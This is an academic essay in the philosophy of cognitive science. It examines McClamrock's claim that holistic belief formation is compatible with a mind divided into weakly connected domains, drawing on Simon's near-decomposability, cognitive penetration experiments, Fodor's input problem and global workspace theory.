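The politics domain receives no information about coffee and would have responded the same way if the woman had caught him cheating at cards. But if he had bought a different brand, she might have voted differently, so the politics domain is indirectly sensitive to the brand of coffee. Each domain works only on its own beliefs and the short messages it receives, so a psychologist could study one without a theory of everything the woman believes.

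This example shows how a system with separate domains could be isotropic. It is harder to see how such a system could be Quinean. Each domain might send another subsystem the number of its own beliefs that a hypothesis would force it to give up. By adding up these numbers, that subsystem would get a rough measure of conservatism without examining the beliefs themselves. But the total would omit any conflict that appears only when beliefs from two domains are combined.

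The example also assumes that the shopping domain sends the brand of the coffee and not its price, although only the people domain contains the information that makes the brand matter. McClamrock does not explain how a system would make this choice. For vision, he says that the choice of what to pass on may depend on anything, just as belief formation does. So he may have moved Fodor's problem from the domains to whatever selects the messages between them.

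### Holism as an ideal

McClamrock also diagnoses the holists' mistake, using a distinction from David Marr's *Vision* (1982). Marr's computational level concerns what a system does and why, and his algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures it uses. A third level concerns the physical mechanism. A cash register, for example, does addition at the computational level. Its algorithm might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry whenever a sum exceeds nine.

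Holism may be true at the computational level, as an ideal of reasoning, but false at the algorithmic level, which concerns the procedures people use. Wilson makes a similar point about norms of good reasoning.

McClamrock compares the ideal of perfectly rational belief with two others. Physicists can treat the molecules of a gas as points because real gases behave similarly enough. Economists have had less success with their ideal consumers, since real ones "don't even read the labels". He suspects that the ideal of rational belief is more like the economists' ideal. In some experiments, people ignore relevant information even when the experimenter has just given it to them. He also doubts that his political views have ever affected his judgement about whether the Celtics would win by enough points for a bet on them to pay off.

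The argument about messages explains how a distant belief could affect a person's conclusion, while this diagnosis suggests that distant beliefs often have no effect. McClamrock can use both, since messages might pass between domains only occasionally. But the diagnosis cannot replace the argument about messages, because people sometimes do connect distant subjects, and a theory of thought has to explain how.

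Two years later, in *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) criticised the distinction he had relied on. He argued that Marr's step from the computational to the algorithmic level combines two different changes, dividing a system into smaller parts and describing its symbols by their form instead of their role. The second can happen without the first. For example, programmers may write instructions as readable abbreviations, which correspond almost one for one to the numbers that the processor uses. If we describe the program by these numbers instead, we lose information about what each one is for, but the units stay the same size.

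This criticism weakens the diagnosis. People's actual procedures could fall far short of ideal reasoning without having separable parts, since a single careless process could also ignore most of what a person knows.

The later paper also considers how far a system can depart from an ideal before the ideal stops being useful. If an adding machine makes errors only above some enormous number, we can still explain its behaviour by saying that it adds. If it makes errors whenever the total exceeds 7, we probably can't. Epistemological holism might still be a correct account of how people ought to reason even if they depart from it as often as the second machine departs from addition, but psychologists could then learn very little from it about how people think.

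### Does knowledge change what people see?

In 1989, McClamrock knew of no evidence directly against his conjecture about priming. Researchers have since argued at length about cognitive penetration, the influence of beliefs and desires on perceptual processing itself.

Clarke (2020), in *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation*, explains which influences count as cognitive penetration. One example would be someone seeing an orange heart shape as redder than it was because he believed that hearts are usually red. It doesn't count if someone decides to turn his head and sees different things, because the decision only changes the light that reaches his eyes. Nor does it count if a student expects to fail an exam, gets a migraine and sees flashing lights, because the lights have no sensible connection with what she believes.

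Some of the evidence comes from a speech experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Listeners were played sentences in which the first sound of a word ending in "-eel" was missing. They heard "wheel" if the sentence went on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentioned an orange. An association between the words "axle" and "wheel", like the one between "nurse" and "doctor", might be enough to explain this result, even though it looks like an effect of general knowledge about cars and fruit. A language module could contain such associations in its own vocabulary.

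Sceptics attribute many other reported effects to judgement, memory or attention, as they do with the heavy ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, revised in July 2025, concludes that the case for cognitive penetration is weaker than its supporters claim.

*Changing What You See by Changing What You Know* (2017) argues that knowledge affects perception, and distinguishes the lasting effects of past experience from the effects of a cue given at the time. For example, years of reading may change how a person's visual system handles letters, whereas being told that a certain figure can look like a letter makes people more likely to see it as a single three-dimensional object. Fodor could accept the first kind of effect, but the second kind, which includes the Dalmatian example, is harder for him to explain.

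McClamrock's explanation works best if the viewer can form an image of the right shape. It is less clear how it applies to a vague hint. *Effects of meaningfulness on perception* (2018) reports an experiment in which participants tried to name the objects in fifteen Mooney images. They were right 11 per cent of the time without help, and 40 per cent of the time with a hint such as "animal" or "musical instrument". "Animal" does not specify a shape, since a snake and a horse look very different. Participants may have tried out images of several animals, or the word may have prepared their vision in some other way. The hint may also just have helped them guess. Someone who can make out four legs is more likely to say "dog" than "table" if she knows the picture shows an animal.

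*Making the Invisible Visible* (2010) raises a more direct problem for the conjecture. In its experiments, a verbal cue helped people detect a visual stimulus, but a visual cue did not. Perceptual priming usually depends so much on physical resemblance that even changing the typeface between prime and target matters. If the verbal cue had worked by this kind of priming, the visual cue should have been at least as useful. McClamrock had assumed that primes from inside and outside the mind work by the same process, and this result suggests that they do not.

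*Words affect visual perception by activating object shape representations* (2018) supports the part of the conjecture about shape, as its title indicates. On this view, when someone hears "dog" before seeing a picture, the word makes information about the shape of dogs available to her visual system. This does not show that vision receives anything more than a shape. The input would still be narrow, even if its effect differs from that of seeing a picture of a dog.

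Research on mental imagery also supports the idea of an extra input. Clarke describes an experiment by James Brockmole and colleagues in which participants saw twelve dots in a five-by-five grid, then another twelve, and had to find the one missing dot. If the second set came within about 50 milliseconds, their visual systems combined the two and they could find the gap. After 100 milliseconds they did badly, because they could remember only about four dots from the first set. But if they had at least a second and a half and imagined the first dots still in place, as instructed, they did almost as well as when they saw all 24 at once.

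They might have combined the imagined and visible dots in thought rather than in vision. Clarke describes a second experiment, by Joel Pearson and colleagues, that makes an effect on vision more plausible. When each eye sees a different pattern, people usually see one pattern and then the other, not a mixture. Participants who had just imagined one of the patterns were more likely to see that one. A faint picture of the pattern had the same effect, but a bright one did not. So an imagined pattern seems to affect vision much as weak stimulation from the eyes does. This fits McClamrock's conjecture better than the experiments with verbal cues do.

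Clarke concludes that cognitive penetration need not conflict with encapsulation. He suggests that vision may consist of a series of modules, each passing its output to the next. A mental image could affect what passes between two modules without becoming part of either module's stored information. He therefore distinguishes a module's inputs, which change constantly, from its database, which stays fixed.

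Clarke also says it would count against this proposal if researchers found that beliefs affect vision at arbitrary points, where no module is likely to end, or that a perceptual process uses beliefs while it is running. Burnston and Cohen, in *Perceptual Integration, Modularity, and Cognitive Penetration*, think the best evidence shows significant interaction between sources of information at all levels of perception. This would be a serious problem for Clarke if those sources included beliefs, but a much smaller one if they were only other senses.

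Some theorists think the brain has no such boundaries. They describe it, on the predictive processing account, as a series of levels, each of which predicts the activity of the level below and receives only the errors in its predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andy Clark concludes that the line between perception and thought may disappear. Jakob Hohwy replies that beliefs will affect perception only if the input is noisy or uncertain. This might explain why knowledge helps a viewer see the Dalmatian in an unclear picture but doesn't dispel the Müller-Lyer illusion, whose lines are sharply drawn.

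Zoe Drayson adds that even if each level influences the next one down, the highest level need not influence the lowest. For example, a head office might change how its branches file records, and the branches might affect their customers, without the new filing system affecting the customers.

In 2026 researchers at NYU Langone Health published a study of what people retain after seeing a clear version of a Mooney image. NYU Langone's *Researchers Find Brain Mechanism Behind Flashes of Intuition* reports that in an earlier study by the same group, participants became twice as good at recognising such images once they had seen the clear versions. In the new study, changing an image's size did not affect this benefit, but moving or rotating the image reduced it. If participants had retained only the fact that the picture showed a dog, rotating it should have mattered less. The researchers concluded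 that people store patterns they have seen, not more abstract information such as the breed of a dog. Brain recordings suggested that people draw on these patterns in the high-level visual cortex.

This result agrees with McClamrock's view that vision responds to form but does not support his comparison with priming. *Neural and Computational Mechanisms Underlying One-shot Perceptual Learning in Humans*, the 2025 preprint of the study, describes the effect of a single viewing as long-lasting, whereas priming fades quickly. The clear picture seems to add something to vision's own store. That would count against Clarke's view that the store is fixed, but it would not mean that vision can search a person's beliefs. Because participants saw the object instead of being told about it, the study also does not explain how a sentence about a Dalmatian changes what someone sees.

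The same team built an image-recognition program with one module that stored information from earlier images and another that used it to interpret new ones. According to NYU Langone, after enough training the program could learn from a single viewing much as people do, and did so better than leading programs without such a store. This shows that a visual system divided this way can work, but it is weaker evidence that the brain has the same division, because the researchers built the division into the program.

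The comparison with ordinary priming has therefore not held up well as a general explanation. The claim that vision can receive a limited, shape-like input from elsewhere in the mind has better support, though researchers still disagree about whether vision receives anything more. McClamrock's conclusion that holism and decomposition are compatible does not depend on either claim, since the arithmetic subroutine shows that a process can be indirectly sensitive to almost anything. The experiments bear on whether any part of a human mind works this way.

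### What a message leaves out

Even if vision works as McClamrock suggests, thought may work differently. Vision needs almost nothing a viewer knows about Fido except his shape, but a conceptual domain may need the reasons behind another domain's conclusion.

In the coffee example, the politics domain receives the message "do not rely on him". Whether this is good advice depends on the reason for the boycott. If people are boycotting brand X because the company finances a candidate, her companion's purchase may reveal something about his political judgement. If the boycott concerns the treatment of animals, the purchase may reveal little about whether his views on taxes are sound. The politics domain can't distinguish these cases using the message alone.

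The people domain could send a more specific message, such as "do not rely on him about taxes". But to determine whether this message was justified, it would need some information about the political questions at issue, which would make the two domains less separate.

A short message is often enough. A patient can follow a pharmacist's advice not to take two medicines together without knowing any chemistry. But if she wants to know whether half a dose would be safe, or whether she could take one in the morning and the other at night, she needs to know the reason for the advice or ask again. Similarly, a conceptual domain could request more information when a message was not specific enough. This would preserve the division between domains as long as such requests were fairly rare.

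Messages can also become out of date. Suppose the woman learns that her companion bought the coffee before the boycott began. She no longer has a reason to distrust him, but her distrust may persist in the politics domain. In *Epistemological Holism and Semantic Holism*, Cornwell describes a similar disadvantage of beliefs that modules produce. A person may have information that should have led her to reject such a belief, but the module did not take it into account. To keep outdated messages from having this effect, the people domain would have to record the messages it sent and the reasons for them, and send a correction when a reason turned out to be false.

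A different mistake could arise if the shopping domain also sent a warning about the companion directly to the politics domain. The politics domain might then count the same purchase twice, as two independent reasons to distrust him. A label showing where each warning originally came from would prevent this, but the domains would then have to exchange some information about a message's role as well as its content, which McClamrock's proposal rules out. With a few labels, each domain would still have very limited access to the others. But if every message had to include all the reasoning behind it, the domains would not be isolated in any useful sense.

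The coffee example raises another difficulty. On the account with three domains, no domain contains the whole argument, but the woman can easily explain it to a friend, from the brand of coffee to her vote. Something in her mind must be able to combine the steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general version of this difficulty the domain integration problem, and reports Carruthers's suggestion that language solves it. Each domain's conclusions might be put into words, which the language system could then combine into sentences about coffee, boycotts and voting. Critics doubt that language can do this. If it can, the language system might need only the other domains' conclusions, not the rest of their contents.

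## A formal account of weakly connected subsystems

McClamrock does not say how little information must pass between two conceptual domains for them to count as separate. He borrows the idea of weak interaction from Herbert Simon, and the mathematics behind it comes from economics. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) worked out how a system behaves if its parts affect one another only slightly. Their results make the idea of a separable part more precise, but they fit McClamrock's domains less well than he suggests.

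### Heat in a building

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ greatly from one another. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

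The building illustrates two properties of nearly decomposable systems. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only through their aggregate behaviour. One room affects another through its overall temperature, and it hardly matters which of its cubicles was once the warmest. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures across the whole building.

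Simon represents the building by a matrix, a table of numbers that measure how readily heat flows between any two cubicles. If we list cubicles from the same room together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is zero or very small. Ando and Simon analyse such a system as independent subsystems, one for each block, and an aggregate system with one variable for each block. They use this result to justify economists' common practice of studying one part of an economy while ignoring its weak links with the rest.

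### An example with four rooms

A smaller example shows how this works. Rooms A and B form one pair, and rooms C and D form another. Each pair corresponds to one of Simon's rooms, and each room to a cubicle. At each step, a room keeps 0.59 of its temperature, takes 0.40 from its partner and takes 0.01 from one room in the other pair. The matrix looks like this:

| New temperature of | from A | from B | from C | from D |
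|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

If the rooms start at 100, 80, 20 and 0 degrees, their temperatures change as follows:

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 91.20 | 87.20 | 12.80 | 8.80 |
| 2 | 88.82 | 88.02 | 11.98 | 11.18 |
| 5 | 86.16 | 86.15 | 13.85 | 13.84 |
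| 100 | 55.30 | 55.30 | 44.70 | 44.70 |

To see why the pairs settle so quickly, subtract B's new temperature from A's:

*new (A − B) = 0.19 (A − B) + 0.01 (C − D)*.

The difference within each pair starts at 20 degrees and shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step. The averages of the two pairs change much more slowly. Each pair's new average is 0.99 times its old one plus 0.01 times the other pair's, so the difference between the averages shrinks by only 2 per cent at each step.

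Suppose we ignored the weak links and treated A and B as an isolated pair, in which each room's new temperature is 0.60 of its own plus 0.40 of its partner's. We would predict 92 and 88 degrees after one step, both less than a degree too high. The error would be nearly 4 degrees after five steps and almost 35 after 100.

Each pair also affects the other only in aggregate, as Simon's second property requires. If C and D start at 10 degrees each, instead of at 20 and 0, A and B have the same temperatures after five steps as before, to two decimal places. But if C and D start at 40 and 20, which raises their average, A and B are about a degree warmer.

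In the long run, all four rooms approach 50 degrees, the average of their starting temperatures. Each room's final temperature therefore depends equally on all four starting temperatures, although no room takes more than 0.01 of its new temperature from the other pair in a single step. The weak links between the pairs only delay this global dependence. If beliefs behaved like temperatures, a psychologist could ignore other domains when explaining a quick judgement, but not when explaining how someone's opinions changed over several years.

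The links between the pairs must also be weak compared with those inside them. Suppose each room kept 0.98 of its temperature and took 0.01 from its partner and 0.01 from a room in the other pair. The links between pairs would be as weak as before, but from the same starting temperatures, the differences within pairs would shrink by 2 per cent at each step, no faster than the difference between the pairs. We would have no reason to group A with B instead of with C. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, therefore related the accuracy of Ando and Simon's approximation to the strongest link between blocks and to properties of the blocks themselves, including how hard they are to divide further.

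### Why nearly decomposable systems might be common

Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all the systems we can imagine, but he thinks they are common in nature. He suggests an evolutionary reason, which he illustrates with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and combines ten of the larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

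Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added. An exact calculation from the same assumptions gives about 2,000. He infers that complex systems evolve much faster if they can develop from smaller systems that are already stable.

Simon's argument is a reason to expect an evolved brain to have parts, but the parts could be of many kinds. Stable cells and tissues would satisfy it even if every thought could draw on any stored belief. The argument concerns how a system is put together, whereas Fodor asked what information its processes can use once it is working.

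Simon also considers the possibility that nature seems nearly decomposable to us because we fail to notice or understand the systems that are not. If a system is complex and every element interacts strongly with many others, predicting its behaviour may require more memory and calculation than we can manage. Fodor had the same worry about central processes.

A system may be nearly decomposable except for one widely connected part. According to Simon, the price of a commodity in an economy depends mainly on a few other commodities, but consumption is strongly linked to most other subsystems. Economists can still use the theory if they treat consumption as a special case. If language combines the conclusions of separate domains, as Carruthers suggests, psychologists might have to treat it as a similar exception.

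### Weak links and narrow interfaces

McClamrock presents Simon's account alongside one by the American philosopher John Haugeland. In *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism*, Haugeland (1978) describes a style of explanation that treats a system's internal states as meaningful and, unlike mathematical physics, is not mainly concerned with equations. As McClamrock explains it, the components are "intentional black boxes" that affect one another only through a limited class of meaningful inputs and outputs. A chess-playing machine might have one box that generates possible moves, another that evaluates them, and a third that determines when the machine has found a good enough move. The third box could use the evaluations without access to the calculations behind them.

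Haugeland later defined an interface as a point of contact where the interactions between components are "well-defined, reliable, and relatively simple". Aizawa, in *Haugeland on Systems*, objects that some biological systems don't fit this account. Anatomists speak of the muscular system, for example, although the muscles that turn the eye have no natural interface with those of the calf. These muscles seem to belong together because they do similar work in a similar way. This is a fair point about how scientists use the word "system", but it means that a shared function is no evidence of a narrow interface. Psychologists may group several abilities as "reasoning" without having shown that those abilities form a component in Haugeland's sense.

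In Haugeland's terms, interaction is high-bandwidth within a component and low-bandwidth between components. Adams and Maher's *Cognitive Spread* illustrates this with a university department choosing a new colleague. Its members work closely together in a long meeting and then send the dean's office a simplified report of the result.

The report carries little information, but it may have a large effect. If the dean acts on it, the university may employ the new colleague for thirty years. So a link can be narrow without being weak. The reverse is also possible, as when an editor reads long letters from a thousand readers but lets each one change her newspaper only slightly.

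McClamrock describes vision with one extra input both as a black box and as a component of a nearly decomposable system. The first description fits better. The image of a dog may contain little information, but on his account it changes what the viewer sees in the picture. In the coffee example, "do not rely on him" might likewise change the woman's vote within seconds. If messages were rare, the domains could be nearly independent between them, but the effect of a message need not be small or slow.

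The theorem about weak links also applies to linear systems, in which doubling a change doubles its effect. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, obtained similar results for the long-run behaviour of one kind of nonlinear system, a model of price changes. But reasoning differs from heat flow in ways that neither result covers. For example, someone may need two premises together to reach a conclusion, so a short message that supplies the missing one can have a much larger effect than its length suggests.

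### How narrow an interface must be

Even a domain that received a complete copy of the person's other beliefs every second would depend on them only through its inputs. McClamrock's proposal therefore has substance only if those inputs carry little information compared with what the rest of the system contains.

We can measure both quantities in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and a message that picks out one of *N* possibilities carries at most log₂ *N* bits. If the woman's shopping domain distinguishes 128 brands of coffee, it can send another domain a 7-bit message identifying the one she is drinking. If the shopping domain also contains 1,000 independent yes-or-no beliefs, those beliefs alone hold 1,000 bits, so the message leaves out almost all of the domain's information.

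McClamrock's comparison is slightly different, in that the information passing through a bottleneck is small compared with the total that the subsystem itself uses. This rules out some trivial parts. A light switch receives very little information from the rest of a building, but it has so little internal structure that treating it as a separate subsystem explains hardly anything.

The number of messages matters as well as their size. The shopping domain could send 150 messages of 7 bits each, which is more than 1,000 bits in total and enough to convey all its yes-or-no beliefs. A narrow channel therefore limits how much information can reach another domain in a given time, but not necessarily the total that can reach it eventually.

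It also matters which domain chooses the messages. With twenty yes-or-no questions, the politics domain could single out any one of about a million items stored elsewhere. It would receive only 20 bits but come close to searching the person's beliefs, which an encapsulated system is supposed to be unable to do. Requests for more information therefore threaten the separation of domains more than we would expect from the length of the answers.

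There is no set number of bits at which a part becomes encapsulated. *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate* argues that Fodor's definition leaves it unclear how impermeable to outside information a mechanism must be. It recommends network science, which has measures of modularity that researchers have also applied to artificial neural networks. With such a measure, we could say that one system is more modular than another without setting a minimum for either.

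### One bit from a thousand beliefs

A subsystem can depend on everything a person believes even through the narrowest possible channel. Suppose there are 1,000 statements, each of which a woman either believes or does not. One subsystem sends another a single bit, which is 1 if the number of statements she believes is odd and 0 if it is even. The bit rules out only half of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of beliefs, but it flips if she changes her mind about any one statement.

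If the second subsystem makes her choose tea when it receives a 1 and coffee when it receives a 0, then her choice of drink depends on all 1,000 beliefs. But the subsystem has no access to the individual beliefs, so it could not identify which one had changed.

If the first subsystem instead reported the proportion of the statements she believed, changing her mind about one of them would alter the report by only a tenth of a percentage point. This would be closer to how the two pairs of rooms affect each other. The odd-or-even message is as short as possible, but every belief makes the largest possible difference to it.

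The second subsystem is thus indirectly sensitive to every belief, as McClamrock's argument requires, but whatever sends the message must first take every belief into account. It might go through them one at a time, but if it missed a single belief that the woman was as likely to hold as not, the bit it sent would be right only half the time.

Fodor's problem therefore remains for the sender, because the example does not show how to divide the sender into encapsulated parts. The example is also much more demanding than ordinary reasoning, in which most changes of belief do not affect most conclusions. A sender that had to track only the few relevant changes might have less work to do, provided it could identify them.

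### Which structures minds have

A formal theory can show which structures are possible, and McClamrock's claim of compatibility requires no more than that. To apply the theory to a mind, however, we would need to know what the mind's elements are and how strongly they interact. Simon could assume that his building had certain cubicles and that each wall conducted heat at a certain rate, but nobody has comparable information about thought.

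The choice of elements can also change the answer. Instead of giving a temperature for each of the four rooms, we could describe them by four other quantities:

- the average temperature of all four rooms, which stays the same
- the difference between the two pairs' averages, which falls to 0.98 of its value at each step
- the sum of A − B and C − D, which falls to 0.20 of its value
- the result of subtracting C − D from A − B, which falls to 0.18 of its value

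None of these quantities affects the others, so the system now seems to have four completely independent parts, although none of them is a room. The mathematics is correct under both descriptions. We prefer the one in terms of rooms because we already know that the walls separate the rooms. In psychology, a description in terms of beliefs might lead to different divisions from one in terms of concepts or groups of neurons, and we could not use the theory to choose among them.

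Strong interaction also does not reveal what a group of elements does. Adams and Maher describe a bungee jumper whose body and cord are so tightly coupled that we cannot properly explain the movement of one without the other. By the test of interaction they form a single system, but the cord takes no part in the jumper's thinking. Similarly, a matrix of interactions between mental states could show which states belong together, but not whether together they do any of the reasoning.

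## How a system decides what to pass between domains

In the coffee example, the shopping domain somehow passes on the brand but not the price, even though it has no information about the boycott. If any belief can affect what gets passed on, the process that selects it may be as holistic as the one McClamrock wanted to replace.

The selection problem is how a system of separate domains can decide what to send where without a process that surveys all the information it holds. If the shopping domain sent its entire contents, the channel would no longer be narrow. If it always sent the brand and never the price, the woman could not connect an expensive purchase with her suspicion that her companion had come into money. A process that examined every domain could pick the right message, but McClamrock hoped to do without that kind of process.

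### A regress of sorters

Fodor raised a similar objection in 2000 to massive modularity, the view that the mind is modular throughout, including the parts that reason and plan. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had defended this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food and mates, and that natural selection would have favoured modules because they solve such problems quickly and reliably. Critics reply that a few general devices with a library of specialised programs might do just as well. They also point out that people good at one kind of high-level thinking tend to be good at others, which suggests a general mechanism, although modules with shared parts could produce the same correlation.

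Fodor thought massive modularity was false, partly because of what he called the input problem, but he saw its attraction. In a passage Sperber quotes in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, Fodor wrote that the problems of the computational theory arise mainly for processes that are not modular. If every process were modular, those problems might be soluble.

Stephens (2014), in *Framing the web*, sets out the argument. Suppose module M1 works only on representations of type P1, and module M2 only on those of type P2. The regress then goes as follows:

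1. M1 switches on only when it encounters a P1, and M2 only when it encounters a P2.
2. So something must assign representations to these types before either module switches on.
3. Whatever does this must handle both types, so it is less specialised than M1 or M2.
4. If it is also a module, something even less specialised must supply its inputs.
5. The series can end only with a mechanism that accepts every representation, so the mind is not modular throughout.

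Even if this argument succeeds, its conclusion is about specialisation, while McClamrock needs one about encapsulation. A mail-sorting machine handles letters on every subject but reads only the postcode. It is as general as the last mechanism in Fodor's series, yet it uses almost none of the information in the letters.

Sperber makes a similar point about a device that only derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Fodor would not count it as encapsulated, because it works on any subject, but Sperber replies that it has no database to consult.

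The regress is therefore a problem for McClamrock only if sorting requires something like general reasoning. Fodor argued that it sometimes does. Cosmides and Tooby had proposed a module for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting the conditions attached to it. Before this module could look for cheating, something would have to recognise that a social exchange was taking place, and Fodor wrote that this "takes thinking". Speech may have acoustic properties that distinguish it from other sounds, though Fodor admitted that these would not explain how a language module receives written words or signs. Social exchanges seem to share no such properties. Someone who hands over an envelope may be paying a debt, delivering a letter or rehearsing a play.

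Fodor considered stopping the regress by having the senses do the first sorting, an idea Stephens thinks is more promising than Fodor allowed. Seeing another person might activate a set of social modules, each responding to its own cues, just as parts of the visual system respond to depth or motion cues that we never notice. If someone reads or hears about an exchange, the language system might supply the cue.

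This would let a system do some sorting with little computation, but it doesn't explain the coffee example. The tin looks the same before and after the woman hears about the boycott, and nothing about its appearance marks it as relevant to her vote.

*On the input problem for massive modularity* separates the two parts of Fodor's objection. It argues that massive modularity is not self-defeating, and that how modules get the right inputs is a real empirical question but "a problem for everyone". A single general reasoner would also have to find the relevant beliefs among all those it stored. So the selection problem is no reason to prefer an undivided mind, but McClamrock still needs a solution to it.

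### Letting the receiver choose

The second step of the regress assumes that something must sort representations before a module can respond to them. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, deny this. Light and sound reach both the eyes and the ears, but each organ responds to only one of them, so no other organ has to direct light to the eyes or sound to the ears.

They compare modules to enzymes, the molecules that speed up chemical reactions in cells. Many kinds of enzyme have access to the same mixture of chemicals, but each binds only to molecules that fit it. Modules might likewise have access to a common pool of representations, with each responding only to those of the right form.

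This would remove one difficulty from McClamrock's proposal. The shopping domain could put "he bought brand X" into the pool without determining that the brand was important, and the people domain, which contains the information about the boycott, could pick it out. When the woman first heard about the boycott, the people domain might have acquired a template that matched any report of someone buying brand X.

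But the message has to be in the pool, and if the shopping domain puts in only some of its contents, something must still choose which ones. If every domain puts in everything, the pool may become enormous. With 100 domains and 1,000 items from each, it would hold 100,000 items, with ten million possible pairings of an item with a domain. A brain might manage this if it tested many pairings at once and each test was simple.

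A simple test will also miss relevant information. The template for "he bought brand X" would not match "there is a red tin in his kitchen", even if only brand X comes in red tins. Some other domain would have to draw the inference and add the conclusion to the pool. Fodor's difficulty about recognising social exchanges has a similar source, because the representations that should activate a module may have no form in common.

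Barrett and Kurzban define modules by functional specialisation rather than by encapsulation in Fodor's sense. An internet search engine, for example, does a specialised job but has access to the whole internet. They hold that a mechanism can be encapsulated only with respect to particular kinds of information.

The difference between an enzyme and a search engine matters for McClamrock. A domain that worked like an enzyme would remain encapsulated, because it could not look for items that did not come to it, while one that worked like a search engine would be specialised but not encapsulated. Barrett and Kurzban's definition allows both kinds of domain.

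According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pietraszewski and Wertz claim that the whole dispute about massive modularity rests on a confusion, because supporters are talking about specialisation and opponents about encapsulation. Egeland replied in 2024 that most supporters also require domain specificity, and that some opponents also treat it as the main test of modularity. If he is right, the two sides do disagree about how much of the mind is domain specific. But settling that disagreement in favour of massive modularity would not show that information flow between domains is limited.

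A common pool could make thought isotropic, since an item from any domain could reach any other domain with a suitable template. But it does not explain how thought could be Quinean, because a property of a person's whole belief system, such as its simplicity, is not in the pool unless some process has already worked it out.

### Competition for processing

Even if every module can recognise its own inputs, the system may not have enough resources to process every match. Sperber uses this shortage to explain how context affects thinking. He suggests that all the modules with a suitable input are ready to work but compete for these resources.

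Sperber gives the example of waking up to see that the street is wet. He would normally infer that it has been raining. But suppose the street is washed on the first day of every month, and today is the first. If he remembers this, he will not draw the usual inference. Sperber argues that the washing schedule may become more salient when the thoughts of the wet street and of the date are both active, and so attract enough resources to affect his conclusion. On his account, no higher process has to decide that the schedule is relevant.

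To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each active thought adds one unit of activation to every stored belief connected with it, and a stored belief can interrupt a habitual inference only if it has two units. The thought of the wet street adds a unit to the belief about the washing schedule and to beliefs about puddles, drains and slippery shoes. The thought of the date adds a unit to the belief about the schedule and to a belief about when the rent is due. Only the belief about the schedule reaches two units, so the system can find it without comparing the contents of these beliefs or searching the rest.

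The rule also fails predictably. If Sperber has not thought about the date, the schedule gets only one unit, and he concludes that it has rained, even though he could state both the date and the schedule if asked.

This account preserves encapsulation, because each module still uses its own limited database and the context affects only which modules run. But the allocation depends on connections that already exist. Salience could help someone remember a link between the date and the wet street, but it would not explain how anyone first thought of connecting botany with astronomy. A belief can also be salient for the wrong reason, such as a recent quarrel.

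*Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) draws on Bernard Baars's theory that many specialised processes run unconsciously at the same time and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts information from the winning process to all the others, and the processes then compete again. This produces a sequence of conscious thoughts, each of which depends on a great deal of unconscious work.

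They illustrate this with someone who sees an elephant in an inkblot. On their account, a process specialised for elephant shapes is active all along and responds when it detects one, whereas a central process might check whether the blot looked like a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. Each specialised process could output a number for its own relevance, and another component would select the process with the highest number. That component would need to compare only the numbers, not the information behind them.

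Shanahan and Baars also deny that a large store of beliefs must be slow to search. If the store is suitably ordered, a program can rule out half the remaining items at each step, so it needs only about 30 steps to find one item among a billion. They accept that brains do not store information this way. A fast search helps only if the person knows what to look for. The woman might quickly recall everything she had heard about brand X, but something must first prompt her to think of it.

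Analogies are a harder test, because they often depend on a similarity that nobody has noticed. The computer model MAC/FAC, short for "many are called, few are chosen", looks for them in two stages. A crude comparison first reduces a large store of cases to a few. A second comparison, which takes more computation, then finds the case whose structure best matches the current problem. If each stored case has its own matcher and all the matchers work at once, the time required need not grow with the size of the store, although the number of matchers does. A case that fails the crude comparison never reaches the second stage, even if it would have made a good analogy.

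Stephens thinks it would be odd if every specialised process were constantly active. But if the processes were inactive until called, something would have to determine which to call. He suggests that association makes the first selection, and cites an experiment described by the linguist Ray Jackendoff. When people hear "bug" in a sentence, they briefly become faster at recognising both "insect" and "spy" as words. Soon they are faster only for the word that fits the sentence. The mind may therefore begin by activating whatever is associated with a word, relevant or not, and then narrow the selection.

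Letting each process rate its own relevance raises a further difficulty. The shopping domain could give "he bought brand X" a high rating only if it had received information about the boycott. An earlier broadcast might have supplied this, but the domain would need to have kept it. The ratings must also be comparable across processes, because a process that always gave high ratings would dominate a person's thoughts, whatever she was trying to do.

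Brain imaging provides some support for the theory. Shanahan and Baars cite a study in which words activated large areas of the brain when people saw them consciously, but only visual word areas when they did not. This is evidence that the brain broadcasts information, but it does not show that the brain usually broadcasts the most relevant information.

Shanahan and Baars conclude that encapsulation matters much less than Fodor thought, because the whole system can use information from any domain. Yet each specialised process could still be encapsulated, since it would receive one broadcast at a time and could not search the other processes' stores. This is close to what McClamrock had in mind. The main difference is that every domain receives the broadcast.

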